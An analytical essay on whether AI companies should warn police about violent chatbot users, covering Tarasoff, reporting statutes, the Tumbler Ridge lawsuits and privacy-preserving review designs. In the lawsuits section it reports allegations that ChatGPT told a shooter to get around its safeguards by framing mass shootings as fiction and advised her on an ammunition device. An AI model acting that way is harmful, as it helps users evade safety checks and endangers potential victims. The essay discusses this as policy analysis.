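New York went further after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. A 2013 law requires mental health professionals to report patients who are likely to seriously harm themselves or others, even if they haven't threatened a particular person. County officials review the reports and pass on those they agree with, and the state uses the names to take away gun licences and refuse new ones. The New York Times reported that by October 2014 the state's list had about 34,500 people on it, fewer than 300 of whom had a gun permit.

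More than 99% of the people on the list had no permit to take away. The list could still stop them from getting one later, but in most of the state they could own a rifle without one. Nobody knows how many of the 34,500 would have hurt anyone, or how many attacks the law prevented. County officials had forwarded nearly all the reports they received. The clinicians may have been almost always right, but more probably the officials had little basis for disagreeing with them about patients they had never met. Human review at an AI company could fail in the same way if reviewers mostly approve what the software flags.

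### Should AI companies have the same duty?

Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, argues that AI companies should have a narrow duty to warn. *Tarasoff* makes someone responsible because they know about a serious danger and are in a position to act, and AI companies increasingly fit that description because they already check conversations for threats. The duty would apply only when a company's system has flagged a user's behaviour and humans have reviewed it. Courts could then ask whether the company acted reasonably, without first settling whether a chatbot is a product.

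In *Tarasoff*, knowing about a threat was not enough to create a duty to warn. The campus police knew about Poddar's threat and had him in custody, but the court held that they owed Tarasoff no warning. To have such a duty, an AI company would need a special relationship with its user, which Washington's court describes as "definite, established, and continuing". Someone who talks to a chatbot every night about his anger might meet that test, but someone who opens a free account and asks three questions about guns probably wouldn't. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), suggests that a duty might be appropriate where people use a chatbot instead of a therapist. Courts have recognized new special relationships before, so they could recognize this one.

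Lior admits that company reviewers aren't clinicians, and that even clinicians predict violence badly. The *Tarasoff* court dealt with this by judging therapists against the ordinary skill of their profession. Chatbot reviewers have no established professional standards, so a court would have little to compare them with. It could use the companies' published rules, but then companies that promised less would be held to a lower standard. Expert witnesses in threat assessment might provide a better standard, though they usually work with much more information than a chat log.

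A therapist who warns too readily affects a few patients, but a company that does the same could affect thousands of users. In the earlier example of a service with 500 million users, about 3,400 accounts still looked dangerous after human review, and only 428 of them belonged to dangerous people. If the company could be sued for each attack it failed to report but not for each harmless person it reported, its safest choice would be to report all 3,400. It would also have a reason to tell its reviewers to dismiss fewer flags, which would lead it to report many more harmless people.

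This weakens one of Lior's main arguments. She thinks a duty is easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists because the companies owe their users less confidentiality. But confidentiality also discourages therapists from warning too often, since a patient can sue them for revealing a secret without good reason. A company with a duty to report and only a weak duty of confidentiality has much less reason to avoid unnecessary reports. Lawmakers could correct this by making companies liable for careless reports as well as for carelessly failing to report. Lior herself wants the duty to stay narrow because she worries about false positives and government surveillance.

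Most threats to a chatbot may also lack an identifiable victim. As far as the public knows, Van Rootselaar described gun violence to ChatGPT without naming anyone, so California's rule in *Thompson* would probably have excused OpenAI, while Washington's rule in *Volk* might not have. Lior leaves it to the courts to decide how specific a threat has to be. Tobriner's dissent suggests that a company that can't warn a victim may still be able to alert someone close to the user. OpenAI can already do that for teenagers whose parents have linked their accounts. For most adults it can alert only the police, and the *Thompson* majority's objection still applies, because a warning to the police achieves little unless they act on it.

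If the duty to warn begins only when a human has reviewed a flag, a company can avoid it by reviewing less. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance because it is now clear that serious harm can happen. Therapists couldn't avoid the duty this way under *Tarasoff*, which also covered dangers they should have noticed. Applying that standard to AI companies would push them to search everyone's conversations more thoroughly, which is the surveillance Lior wants to avoid. Courts would also find it hard to tell deliberate ignorance from a promise of privacy. A company that lets its software flag a business customer's conversations but doesn't let its staff read them may be protecting that customer's secrets, avoiding a lawsuit, or both.

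## Should the law compel AI companies to report dangerous users?

A legislature could set a reporting rule in advance, whereas a court decides whether a company should have reported a user only after an attack. US federal law lets AI companies report a user who may be about to hurt someone but doesn't require it. European law may require it, and Canada's Parliament is considering a bill that would make companies publish how they decide whether to report users.

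### What the law allows and requires

The most relevant US statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally forbids email and messaging providers to reveal the contents of users' messages. Under an exception in section 2702(b)(8) of title 18 of the US Code, a provider may give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it to do so without delay. As Cheon and colleagues note, providers may also disclose messages to protect their own rights or property, or if they inadvertently come across apparent evidence of a crime. A company that runs software to look for threats would struggle to argue that it came across such evidence inadvertently.

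Congress wrote the act for messages between people, and it may not cover conversations with a chatbot. In the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI cited the act as a reason to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations secret. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ruled that OpenAI hadn't shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). A company could still make a better case later. If the act doesn't apply, companies are freer to report users, because its ban on disclosure wouldn't bind them. Users would also lose the act's rule that the police usually need a warrant to get the contents of their conversations, though the Constitution might still require one.

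European Union law already imposes a duty to report. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act covers *hosting services*, which store information at users' request. If such a service becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly tell the authorities. The crime only has to be likely, not imminent. ChatGPT may count as a hosting service because it stores conversations for users to return to, but its main function is to write replies. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the act, which suggests it accepts that the act covers at least part of its service. If Article 18 does apply to private chats, OpenAI's threshold for reporting, an imminent and credible risk, may be too high for its European users.

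| Law | What triggers it | Must the company report? | Must it search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act (US) | Good-faith belief in an emergency that threatens life or serious injury | No | No |
| Section 2258A, on child abuse material (US) | Actual knowledge of apparent material | Yes | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 (EU) | Awareness of information suggesting a crime that threatens life or safety | Yes, if it is a hosting service | No |
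| Bill C-34 (Canada, not yet law) | The company's own criteria, if it has any | No | No, though regulations could require it to block uploads of child abuse material |

### Compulsory reporting of child abuse material

Section 2258A provides the best evidence of what compulsory reporting does at scale. A US provider must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once it has *actual knowledge* of it, whether or not any danger is imminent. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, compared with a little over two police referrals a day in the third quarter.

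The system has trouble handling the volume of reports. Grossman and colleagues (2024), whose study Cheon and colleagues cite, documented poor-quality reports and overloaded police. The way Congress wrote the law may be partly to blame. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine, but it decides what details to put in each report, so it can comply by sending one that is nearly useless.

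Reports about violence would probably be harder for the police to use than reports of illegal images. When a user writes that he wants to kill his boss, the police have to find out whether he means it, whether he has a weapon and who the boss is. Overloaded officers might do that properly for two users a day but not for 700.

Reporting of child abuse images also depends heavily on whether a company looks for them. In 2023, Facebook made about 17.8 million reports to the center and Apple made 267, though both had the same legal duty to report. Facebook scanned its services for such images, while Apple had dropped a plan to scan the photos its customers stored in the cloud. The companies have different products, but a gap that large mostly reflects how hard each one looked.

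### Why US law doesn't make companies search

Section 2258A expressly does not require providers to monitor their users or search for illegal material. This protects privacy and avoids a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, which generally needs a warrant based on good reason to suspect a particular person or place. A private company that searches its own service for its own reasons doesn't need a warrant. But if the government gets the company to search on its behalf, a court can treat the company as an *agent of the state*, bound by the Fourth Amendment.

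The Supreme Court applied this idea to private railways in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, and allowed tests after some lesser incidents. The Court held that even the optional tests were subject to the Fourth Amendment, because the government had encouraged them and wanted to share the results. It then upheld the tests as reasonable, since an impaired train crew can kill many people. So a compelled search can be constitutional. But a law that made OpenAI check every conversation for signs of violence would be harder to defend, because nearly all affected users would have done nothing suspicious and wouldn't hold dangerous jobs.

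If a court struck down such searches, prosecutors could lose the conversations as evidence, and perhaps also any evidence the police found by following up on them. Some of the dangerous people the law was meant to catch could then go free. Courts have generally held that a duty to report doesn't by itself make a provider an agent of the state, as long as the provider chooses whether to search.

The government may also need a warrant to examine what a company reports. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one image attached to an email. The national center opened the email and three other attachments without a warrant. A federal appeals court treated the center as part of the government and held that this was a search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to view images that Google's software had matched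 but no Google employee had looked at. Other appeals courts have disagreed on similar facts.

Under the reasoning in *Wilson*, the police might need a warrant to read a chat that software had flagged and the company had forwarded unread. Having an employee read the chat first would avoid this, but it would intrude further on the user's privacy. The police can act without a warrant in an emergency, so the need for one would mostly affect reports of less immediate danger, and a broad duty to report would add many of those.

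### Canada's bill would make companies disclose their criteria

Canada's government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) on June 10, 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would regulate social media and large public chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship. The government would later set how many users a chatbot needs to count as large. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* describes the bill's rule on police notifications as a direct response to the shooting.

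Each chatbot company would have to submit a "digital safety plan" to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and publish a version of it. The plan would describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide whether to notify the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. It would also state how many notifications the company had made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances and anything else that could harm an investigation.

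The bill wouldn't require a company to report anyone. A company with no criteria for doing so could apparently comply by disclosing that it has none. The Commission would have to consult the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the Privacy Commissioner, then issue non-binding guidelines on when companies "should" notify the force. Courts might still treat those guidelines as the professional standard that chatbot reviewers now lack.

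A company that broke the act could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If it defied an order from the Commission, a court could fine it up to $20 million or 5% of that revenue. A company could face these penalties for hiding its criteria, but not for failing to report a particular user.

The bill doesn't require companies to search for harmful content, but a separate duty would apply when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. This would require software to check what every user writes, though it could do so within the conversation, without storing a flag or telling an employee. A novelist who triggered it by mistake would then see an unwanted suggestion but wouldn't be reported to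 the police.

The published figures would fill some gaps in OpenAI's announcement about its 200 referrals, such as which agencies received them. But the bill doesn't expressly require companies to disclose how many people the police found to be harmless, or how many conversations employees read. Accredited researchers could request some company data, but not the circumstances of a notification. These limits protect users and investigations, but would make it hard for outsiders to measure how often companies report the wrong people.

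The minister would have to start a review within three years of that part of the act taking effect, and the review would recommend whether to make reporting compulsory. It must analyse how well companies' measures ensure that dangerous content reaches the police. The bill does not expressly require it to count the harmless people whom companies reported. A review that covered only missed cases would almost always favour more reporting, so Parliament could improve the bill considerably by adding false reports to the review.

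By December 5, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left on the Safe Social Media Act, and it will consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The governing Liberals have a majority. Even if the bill passes, its rules won't take effect quickly. A Conservative MP told the House that the government itself estimated that setting up the regulator and its rules would probably take 12 to 18 months or more (quoted in Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026).

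### The Canadian argument over a duty to report

Supporters of regulation think companies have had long enough to regulate themselves. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* argues that voluntary action hasn't kept pace with online harms. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, said the bill was an important first step, but that its effectiveness would depend on the details (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)).

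Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, wants lawmakers to consider a narrow duty to report. She thinks companies should tell the police about a threat that seriously worries them even if it isn't imminent. But she warned in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that the police couldn't handle a report of every suspicion. She also thought a legal minimum might not differ much from the policy OpenAI already had. If so, the law wouldn't have made OpenAI report Van Rootselaar in June 2025.

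In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the law professor Robert Diab opposes compulsory reporting. He compares chatbot companies with doctors, who must report suspected child abuse, and banks, which must report suspicious transactions. Chatbot companies have to predict what someone will do, and they have much less information than doctors or banks. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had only the chats of the shooter, Van Rootselaar. Doctors had hospitalised her against her will more than once, and the police had removed guns from the lawful owner. The owner, who was not Van Rootselaar, had petitioned to get them back.

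One compromise would send reports to an independent body staffed by threat-assessment experts, who would decide which ones the police should see. Canada already has a similar agency for suspicious bank transactions. Diab objects that companies would still have to scan private conversations, and that the agency would have only fragments of information. The second objection is weaker if the agency can check police records, because it could then have connected Van Rootselaar's chats with the guns. But the agency would also hold a government file on every user a company reported, most of them probably harmless.

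In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist recalls that Canada's government proposed compulsory monitoring and rapid police reporting for online platforms in 2021, then retreated after widespread criticism. Its next bill exempted private messages and didn't require companies to search for harmful content. Geist argues that chatbot conversations deserve the same protection as emails, and prefers a law focused on transparency. Bill C-34 partly follows this advice. It also doesn't require companies to search for harmful content, but its exemption for private messaging covers social media and other online services, not chatbots.

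### What victims are asking the courts to decide

Without waiting for Parliament to act, dozens of victims and family members are suing OpenAI in federal court in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The British Columbia government filed its own suit in October. All of them accuse the company of negligence for not reporting Van Rootselaar, and the victims and families also accuse it of aiding and abetting her. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes its argument that the cases involve the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. If OpenAI succeeds, a Canadian court may decide whether it had a duty to warn.

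OpenAI also denies that it had such a duty. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, in a motion that became public on December 7, the company argued that it doesn't share a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. According to the company, she complained about ChatGPT's newer, more cautious responses, wrote that she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%.

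These figures help OpenAI against the accusation that ChatGPT assisted her. They help less on the failure to warn, because the software detected a request it shouldn't fulfil on 1,800 occasions. But people who write violent fiction may also get many refusals, and OpenAI may not have counted hers until after the shooting. If she did move to another company's model, her case also shows how safer answers can drive a dangerous user to a service that OpenAI can't monitor.

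The magazine Mother Jones has reported more incriminating exchanges, which The Canadian Press summarises. ChatGPT reportedly told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. It also reportedly called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute", and later advised her on improving it. If this is accurate, she discussed physical preparations as well as violent scenarios. If these exchanges took place on her second account, the employees who debated calling the police in June 2025 couldn't have known about them.

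On December 3, Corley refused to seal the conversations as a whole, noting that neither the Canadian police nor the provincial government had asked her to. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing instructions for making weapons. Users' conversations can therefore become public through a lawsuit even when the company that holds them objects. The ruling did not address whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

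OpenAI faces a similar claim from a woman who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which her husband died. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In *Gavalas v. Google*, the complaint alleges that Google had flagged the user's account 38 times. Even if a court accepts that number, it may have to decide whether a company knows something that only its software has detected. The answer would affect any law under which the duty to report begins when the company knows of a threat.

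Other plaintiffs focus on what the chatbot said. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, describes suits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged two young men to kill themselves and another man to kill his mother and then himself. The plaintiffs in one of the suicide cases argue, among other things, that ChatGPT is a defective product. That may be difficult to establish because courts have typically treated software as a service rather than a product. But this approach avoids the question of whether a company must protect strangers from its users, since the plaintiffs blame the company's own chatbot for part of the harm. A company that loses such a case also has reason to make its chatbot safer, while one that loses a failure-to-warn case has reason to report more people.

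### How companies would respond to each rule

When the law doesn't require companies to report dangerous users, they respond mainly to lawsuits and bad publicity. This pressure has had some effect. OpenAI loosened its criteria and made more than 200 referrals in three months, although no US statute required it to. But OpenAI could tighten those criteria again, and when a company reports nobody, the public can't tell whether it checked carefully, checked carelessly or didn't check at all.

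A duty to report would make failures expensive. Suppose a company cares only about its own costs and thinks a flagged user has probability p of carrying out an attack. Let F be the penalty for not reporting someone who attacks, c the cost of making a report, and L what the company pays if the person it reports is harmless. The company saves money by reporting whenever

p · F > c + (1 − p) · L

which is the same as

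p > (c + L) / (F + L)

If F is $10 million, c is $100 and L is zero, the company should report anyone with more than a one in 100,000 chance of attacking. In the earlier example of a service with 500 million users, about one in 1,100 flagged users was dangerous before any human review. Reporting all 500,000 flagged users to the police would cost the company about $50 million. If it used reviewers instead, they would wrongly dismiss 22 of the dangerous users, and if all 22 attacked, the penalties would come to $220 million.

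Suppose the company also has to pay $10,000 for each harmless person it reports. The threshold rises to about one in 1,000, and reporting everyone would cost roughly $5 billion, so the company has reason to review the flags first. A defence for companies that took reasonable care, like the one in Bill C-34, would have a similar effect by reducing the expected penalty for an honest mistake. A duty to report without either measure would probably flood the police with reports.

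As with a duty to warn, the company could avoid having to report by learning less, for instance by no longer running a classifier for violence. Apple's 267 reports show that a company can find very little and still comply with the law. Extending the duty to dangers the company should have noticed would push it to search more, which in the United States could bring back the Fourth Amendment problem.

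A duty to publish criteria gives companies less reason either to report everyone or to stop looking, because it doesn't penalise them for a wrong decision about a particular user. One precedent is a 2025 California law that requires operators of companion chatbots to report, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. If companies published only the number of police referrals, a company with few might look negligent and make more just to improve its figures. Companies should also have to publish how many conversations their employees read, and the police should have to tell them how many referrals turned out to involve no real danger.

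For now, the evidence favours this kind of disclosure over a general duty to report. Companies have published too little about their referrals to show that compulsory ones would prevent many attacks, and the child abuse reporting system shows how easily reports can exceed the capacity to investigate them. But a company could publish a high threshold, follow it exactly and still fail to report a future attacker like Van Rootselaar. If the published figures showed that companies often did this, a legislature could add a narrow duty to report users whom trained reviewers had judged seriously dangerous, with liability for careless reports as well as missing ones. That duty would depend on reviewers recording their honest judgments, which they might be less willing to do if their notes could be used against their employer.

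## How can a system keep users unidentified until there is reason to act?

A company can do a good deal about a dangerous user before anyone learns the user's name. Mistakes also do less harm when the response stays inside the company, because a harmless user may lose a conversation or an account but won't get a visit from the police.

### Responses that stay inside the company

Software can block a dangerous answer without storing any text. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded hacking attempts against Reflection AI's model, Beam. They estimated that blocking everything the company's probe flagged would cut the share that succeeded from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, real attackers would try to adjust to the probe, which the recorded ones couldn't do.

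On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contained warning signs of violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. A criminologist will therefore get a less detailed answer, but no employee has to read her chats to verify her profession.

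Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. A pause is harder to get around than the end of a single chat. It may also have an advantage over a ban, which gives the user a strong reason to open a new account, as Van Rootselaar did. A paused user may wait and return to the old account, where the company can still see the earlier warning signs.

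OpenAI is taking a similar approach to people who ask for child sexual abuse material. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on November 16, describes interventions that interrupt the behaviour and point the person towards help. According to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*, the user may get a warning or a temporary suspension, and repeated violations can lead to permanent removal.

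It is hard to tell how well these measures work, because OpenAI didn't say in its October announcement how many chats ChatGPT had ended or how many accounts the company had paused or banned. Outside evidence on how chatbots respond to a crisis is discouraging. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots on conversations about teenagers' mental health. A prompt designed for teenage users cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but the chatbots still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. The scoring was strict, since a chatbot failed if it made the mistake in any version of a scenario. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the non-profit Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas. If chatbots miss this many hints of suicide, they probably miss many hints of violence too, and a pause or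 a cautious answer can't help when the software hasn't detected the danger.

### Telling someone who knows the user

A parent or friend can do things a company can't, such as lock up a gun. Cheon and colleagues distinguish alerts to such people, which mainly lead to care, from referrals, which can lead to prosecution. Since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence, and the company is working on alerts for account pauses, as Constantin reports. These parents can't read the teenager's conversations.

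In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of the alerts. They had people type risky prompts into a child's account and monitored the linked parent's inbox. Prompts about physical harm only sometimes produced alerts, and those about fraud, hate speech, malware and violations of privacy produced none. OpenAI had promised alerts mainly for acute distress, so the missing fraud alerts may have been deliberate. The inconsistent alerts for physical harm are more worrying, although the prompts came from an AI model and may not resemble what a child in trouble would write.

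More alerts to parents wouldn't necessarily be better. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents wanted alerts that explained the context, while experts worried that constant oversight would make teenagers less open. The experts would tell parents about suicidal thoughts but not about ordinary sadness. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) points out that the parent may also be the person harming the child. An alert could then make the child less safe.

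Adults can choose their own contact, which avoids some of these problems. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, staff don't review a conversation for this feature unless ChatGPT has first told the user that it may alert the contact. This is much more open than any company's policy on police referrals. But users can remove their contact at any time, apparently even after the warning and before the alert goes out. OpenAI doesn't offer the feature in business or university workspaces. Extending it from suicide to violence would create a new difficulty, because a man planning to kill his wife may have named her as his contact, and the alert might either save her life or provoke him.

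### Six stages between a crowd and a name

If these responses aren't enough, the company may have to identify the user. It can delay this by working in stages, learning a little more about fewer people at each one. OpenAI and Anthropic already do parts of what follows, but neither has described a system that does all of it.

| Stage | Who learns what | What has to happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
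| Aggregate report | Staff see patterns across many users | Nothing, because the report can't lead to an account |
| Risk score | Software stores a score under a random code | The score passes a cut-off |
| Review | Trained staff read the relevant passages under the code | They find evidence of serious danger |
| Identification | A few investigators learn the name | They still think there is a danger after checking |
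| Referral | The police get the name and the relevant passages | The danger passes |
| Aftermath | The user learns of the referral and can appeal | The company deletes the records |

Aggregate reports cover all users, and need a minimum cluster size or differential privacy to prevent anyone from being identified. The reports can help improve the detector, but a separate system has to calculate the risk scores. Each account gets a random code that, unlike Maryland's HIV code, can't be worked out from a birth date and a Social Security number.

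Reviewers need the flagged passages and enough of the surrounding conversation to understand them, but they don't need the user's name or payment details. Withholding those details makes the review less intrusive, but it doesn't make the user anonymous, because the conversation itself can identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names and links from the profiles of 338 people who had linked their real identity to their account on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. An AI agent with web search correctly identified 226 of them and named the wrong person 25 times, for $1 to $4 per profile. These people were probably easier to identify than most, because they had never tried to hide. But the agent also identified about nine of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying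 details.

A company can reduce this risk by blocking web searches on reviewers' computers, recording what they open and showing them only short passages. It could also replace "Lincoln High School" with "a school", but reviewers might need the name to recognise a real target.

Before anyone learns the user's identity, the case should meet a published threshold and more than one person should approve. The company could rely on a rule for this, or it could enforce the rule with *secret sharing*, which splits a secret into pieces so that nobody can recover it alone. To require two people, the system hides a secret number s in the equation of a line:

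f(x) = s + a · x

A system can split a secret number s among several people by choosing a random number a and giving each person a different point, called a share, on the line f(x) = s + ax. If s is 7 and a is 3, one person gets f(1) = 10, another gets f(2) = 13 and a third gets f(3) = 16. Any two of them can work out the line and find s, its value at x = 0. One person can't, because a line through a single point can have any value there. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing about s. To require more people, the system replaces the line with a curve that takes more points to determine.

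The secret would be the key that links one code to one account. Each account needs its own key, because otherwise unlocking one user's name would unlock everyone's. One share of the key could go to the safety team, one to the privacy team and one to an outside organisation. Any two shares would be enough to recover the key, so an urgent case wouldn't have to wait if one holder was unavailable. This mainly prevents employees from looking people up casually. It wouldn't stop a company determined to identify a user, since it could search its payment records or connection logs instead. Requiring two approvals also adds little if the second person always agrees, which may be what happened when New York's county officials reviewed clinicians' reports.

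A referral should contain what the police need to prevent the harm: the user's name, any known location, and the relevant passages with the chatbot's replies. The company can withhold the rest of the account's history unless the police get a warrant. Cheon and colleagues recommend in their eight criteria that the user be told once the danger is over, but the company and the police may never decide that it is. A better default would be to notify the user after a fixed period, such as six months, unless the police give a reason to wait. The user could then correct any mistake, and the company would learn of it.

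### Apple's threshold for opening photos

In 2021 Apple proposed a system to search for known child abuse images among the photos people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage. The system would have used secret sharing to prevent Apple's staff from looking at photos before there was reason to act.

Under the design in Apple (2021), each phone would carry an encrypted list of *hashes*, or digital fingerprints, of known abuse images. Apple would include a hash only if child-safety organisations under at least two governments had supplied it, so that no single government could add a picture it disliked. Before uploading a photo, the phone would calculate the photo's hash and compare it with the list using *private set intersection*, a technique that hides the result from the phone. The phone would then upload the photo with a *safety voucher* containing the encrypted result and a small copy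 of the photo.

Vouchers for matching photos would give Apple shares of a key for the user's account. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a secret split into 1,000 shares, where any ten shares reveal the secret but nine reveal nothing. Apple planned to start with a threshold of 30 matches. Below that, it couldn't open any voucher, and fake vouchers from the phone would prevent it from counting the matches. Above it, Apple could open only the matching vouchers. It would then check the pictures with a second hash, according to security engineer Eric Rescorla's blog, Educated Guesswork. If a human reviewer confirmed that they were abuse images, Apple would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the user could appeal.

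Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion. In its tests, 100 million harmless photos produced three false matches. To be safe, Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. If λ is the number of photos in an account multiplied by that rate, and the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more false matches is roughly

λ³⁰ · e^(−λ) / 30!

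when λ is small. For someone with a million photos, λ is 1 and the chance is about one in 10³³, far below one in a trillion.

However, the errors might not be independent, because Apple designed its hash to be the same for pictures that look alike. If one photo in a burst of 30 nearly identical ones matched by mistake, the others might match too, unless the phone removed near-duplicates first. The privacy group Open Privacy also objected that outsiders knew almost nothing about the photos Apple had tested. Human review would have caught most of these false matches, but only after an employee had looked at someone's private pictures.

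Most critics accepted the cryptography and objected to what Apple was building with it. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argued in *Bugs in our Pockets* that once every phone could check its owner's files against a secret list, only policy would prevent governments from adding other material to the list. A software update could extend the search to messages. Apple's rule about two governments only partly addressed this risk, because two governments can want to ban the same material.

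Apple never launched the system. A child-safety campaigner wrote to the company in August 2023 that it had "quietly killed" the plan in December 2022. Apple (2023) replied that it had found no practical way to build the system without endangering users' security and privacy. It had also come to accept that searching for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

Some of these objections are weaker for chatbots. Apple's system would have searched photos that critics thought the company should leave alone, while an AI company already processes every conversation in order to reply. A cryptographic threshold would therefore reduce its employees' current access to conversations. Governments could still press the company to search for more, as they can today.

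### Why words are harder than known images

Apple could count matches because child-safety organisations had already judged the images on the list. The software only had to recognise those images, and Apple stressed that it was not a classifier. No equivalent list exists of sentences people write before they kill someone, so a company has to use a classifier for text, which scores new sentences by their resemblance to earlier examples.

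Counting flags also works badly for text. A crime novelist might write 30 alarming passages in a week, while a man planning to shoot his former boss might mention it in three chats. With a threshold of 30, the company could read the novelist's passages but not the man's chats. A threshold of three would cover both, and many people who were just angry. The novelist's false flags all have the same cause, so 30 of them are hardly better evidence than one. Cryptography can guarantee that staff see nothing until the number of flags reaches a threshold, but it can't make the flags more accurate.

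### When the company stores nothing or doesn't know the user

With zero data retention, a reviewer has nothing to read after the conversation ends, unless the company makes an exception for flagged passages. The company could also keep a hash of each blocked conversation. A user could then appeal by sending in their own copy, which the company would check against the hash to make sure nobody had altered it. This would help users blocked by mistake but not investigators, because a person planning an attack is unlikely to send in the evidence.

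*Confidential computing* runs a model in a sealed part of a computer chip that even the operator can't easily look into. The text must be readable there for the model to answer, so a classifier can read it too. The sealed software could release a passage only when it met a set threshold, as in Apple's design, and the chip can prove to outsiders which software it is running. Users would then depend less on the company's promises about when its staff may read their text. A company could still change the software, but doing so secretly would be harder.

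Abelson and colleagues note that encrypted messaging services still do some moderation using complaints from users and information about who contacts whom. Someone who receives a threat can report it, for example. Complaints would help much less with a chatbot, because no other person is in the conversation to report a plan that a user confides.

A bank that runs a chatbot on another company's model could send a random code for each customer along with the messages. The AI company could then recognise a pattern across one person's chats, block that person without cutting off the whole bank, and tell the bank which code to look up. The AI company wouldn't receive the customer's name until there was a reason to share it, but this depends on the bank having someone competent to assess the flag, which a small business probably won't have. An employer may have a conflict of interest if the flagged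 user is an employee who has written angrily about a manager. In such cases the AI company could ask for the name only after its own reviewers had approved an identification.

### How long to keep a flag

Most flags in the earlier example are false, so keeping them all would mean storing records mainly about harmless people. If software flagged 500,000 different harmless users every year, a company that kept flagged passages for two years would hold alarming excerpts from about a million of them. It could avoid most of this by deleting the passages soon after a reviewer dismissed a flag and keeping only a count for statistics.

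Cases that worry reviewers but don't meet the threshold for identification are harder. Van Rootselaar attacked more than seven months after OpenAI banned her first account, so a 90-day limit would have deleted the warning signs before the shooting. A year would have been long enough, though one case is a poor basis for choosing a limit. The company could keep such passages under a code for a year and extend that only if new evidence appeared. As with Washington State's HIV codes, deletion would have to include every copy of the link between the code and the person.

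After a referral, the company should keep the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies, until any appeal or trial is over, and restrict access to it. Deleting it early could protect the company more than the user.

### One design with two thresholds

The earlier example shows that the number of users identified depends heavily on the threshold for identification. In it, a service has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning serious violence. Software flags 450 of these and about 500,000 harmless users. Reviewers read the flagged passages with a code in place of each user's name, and pass on 428 dangerous users and 500 harmless ones. Two more people then decide whether to unlock each name.

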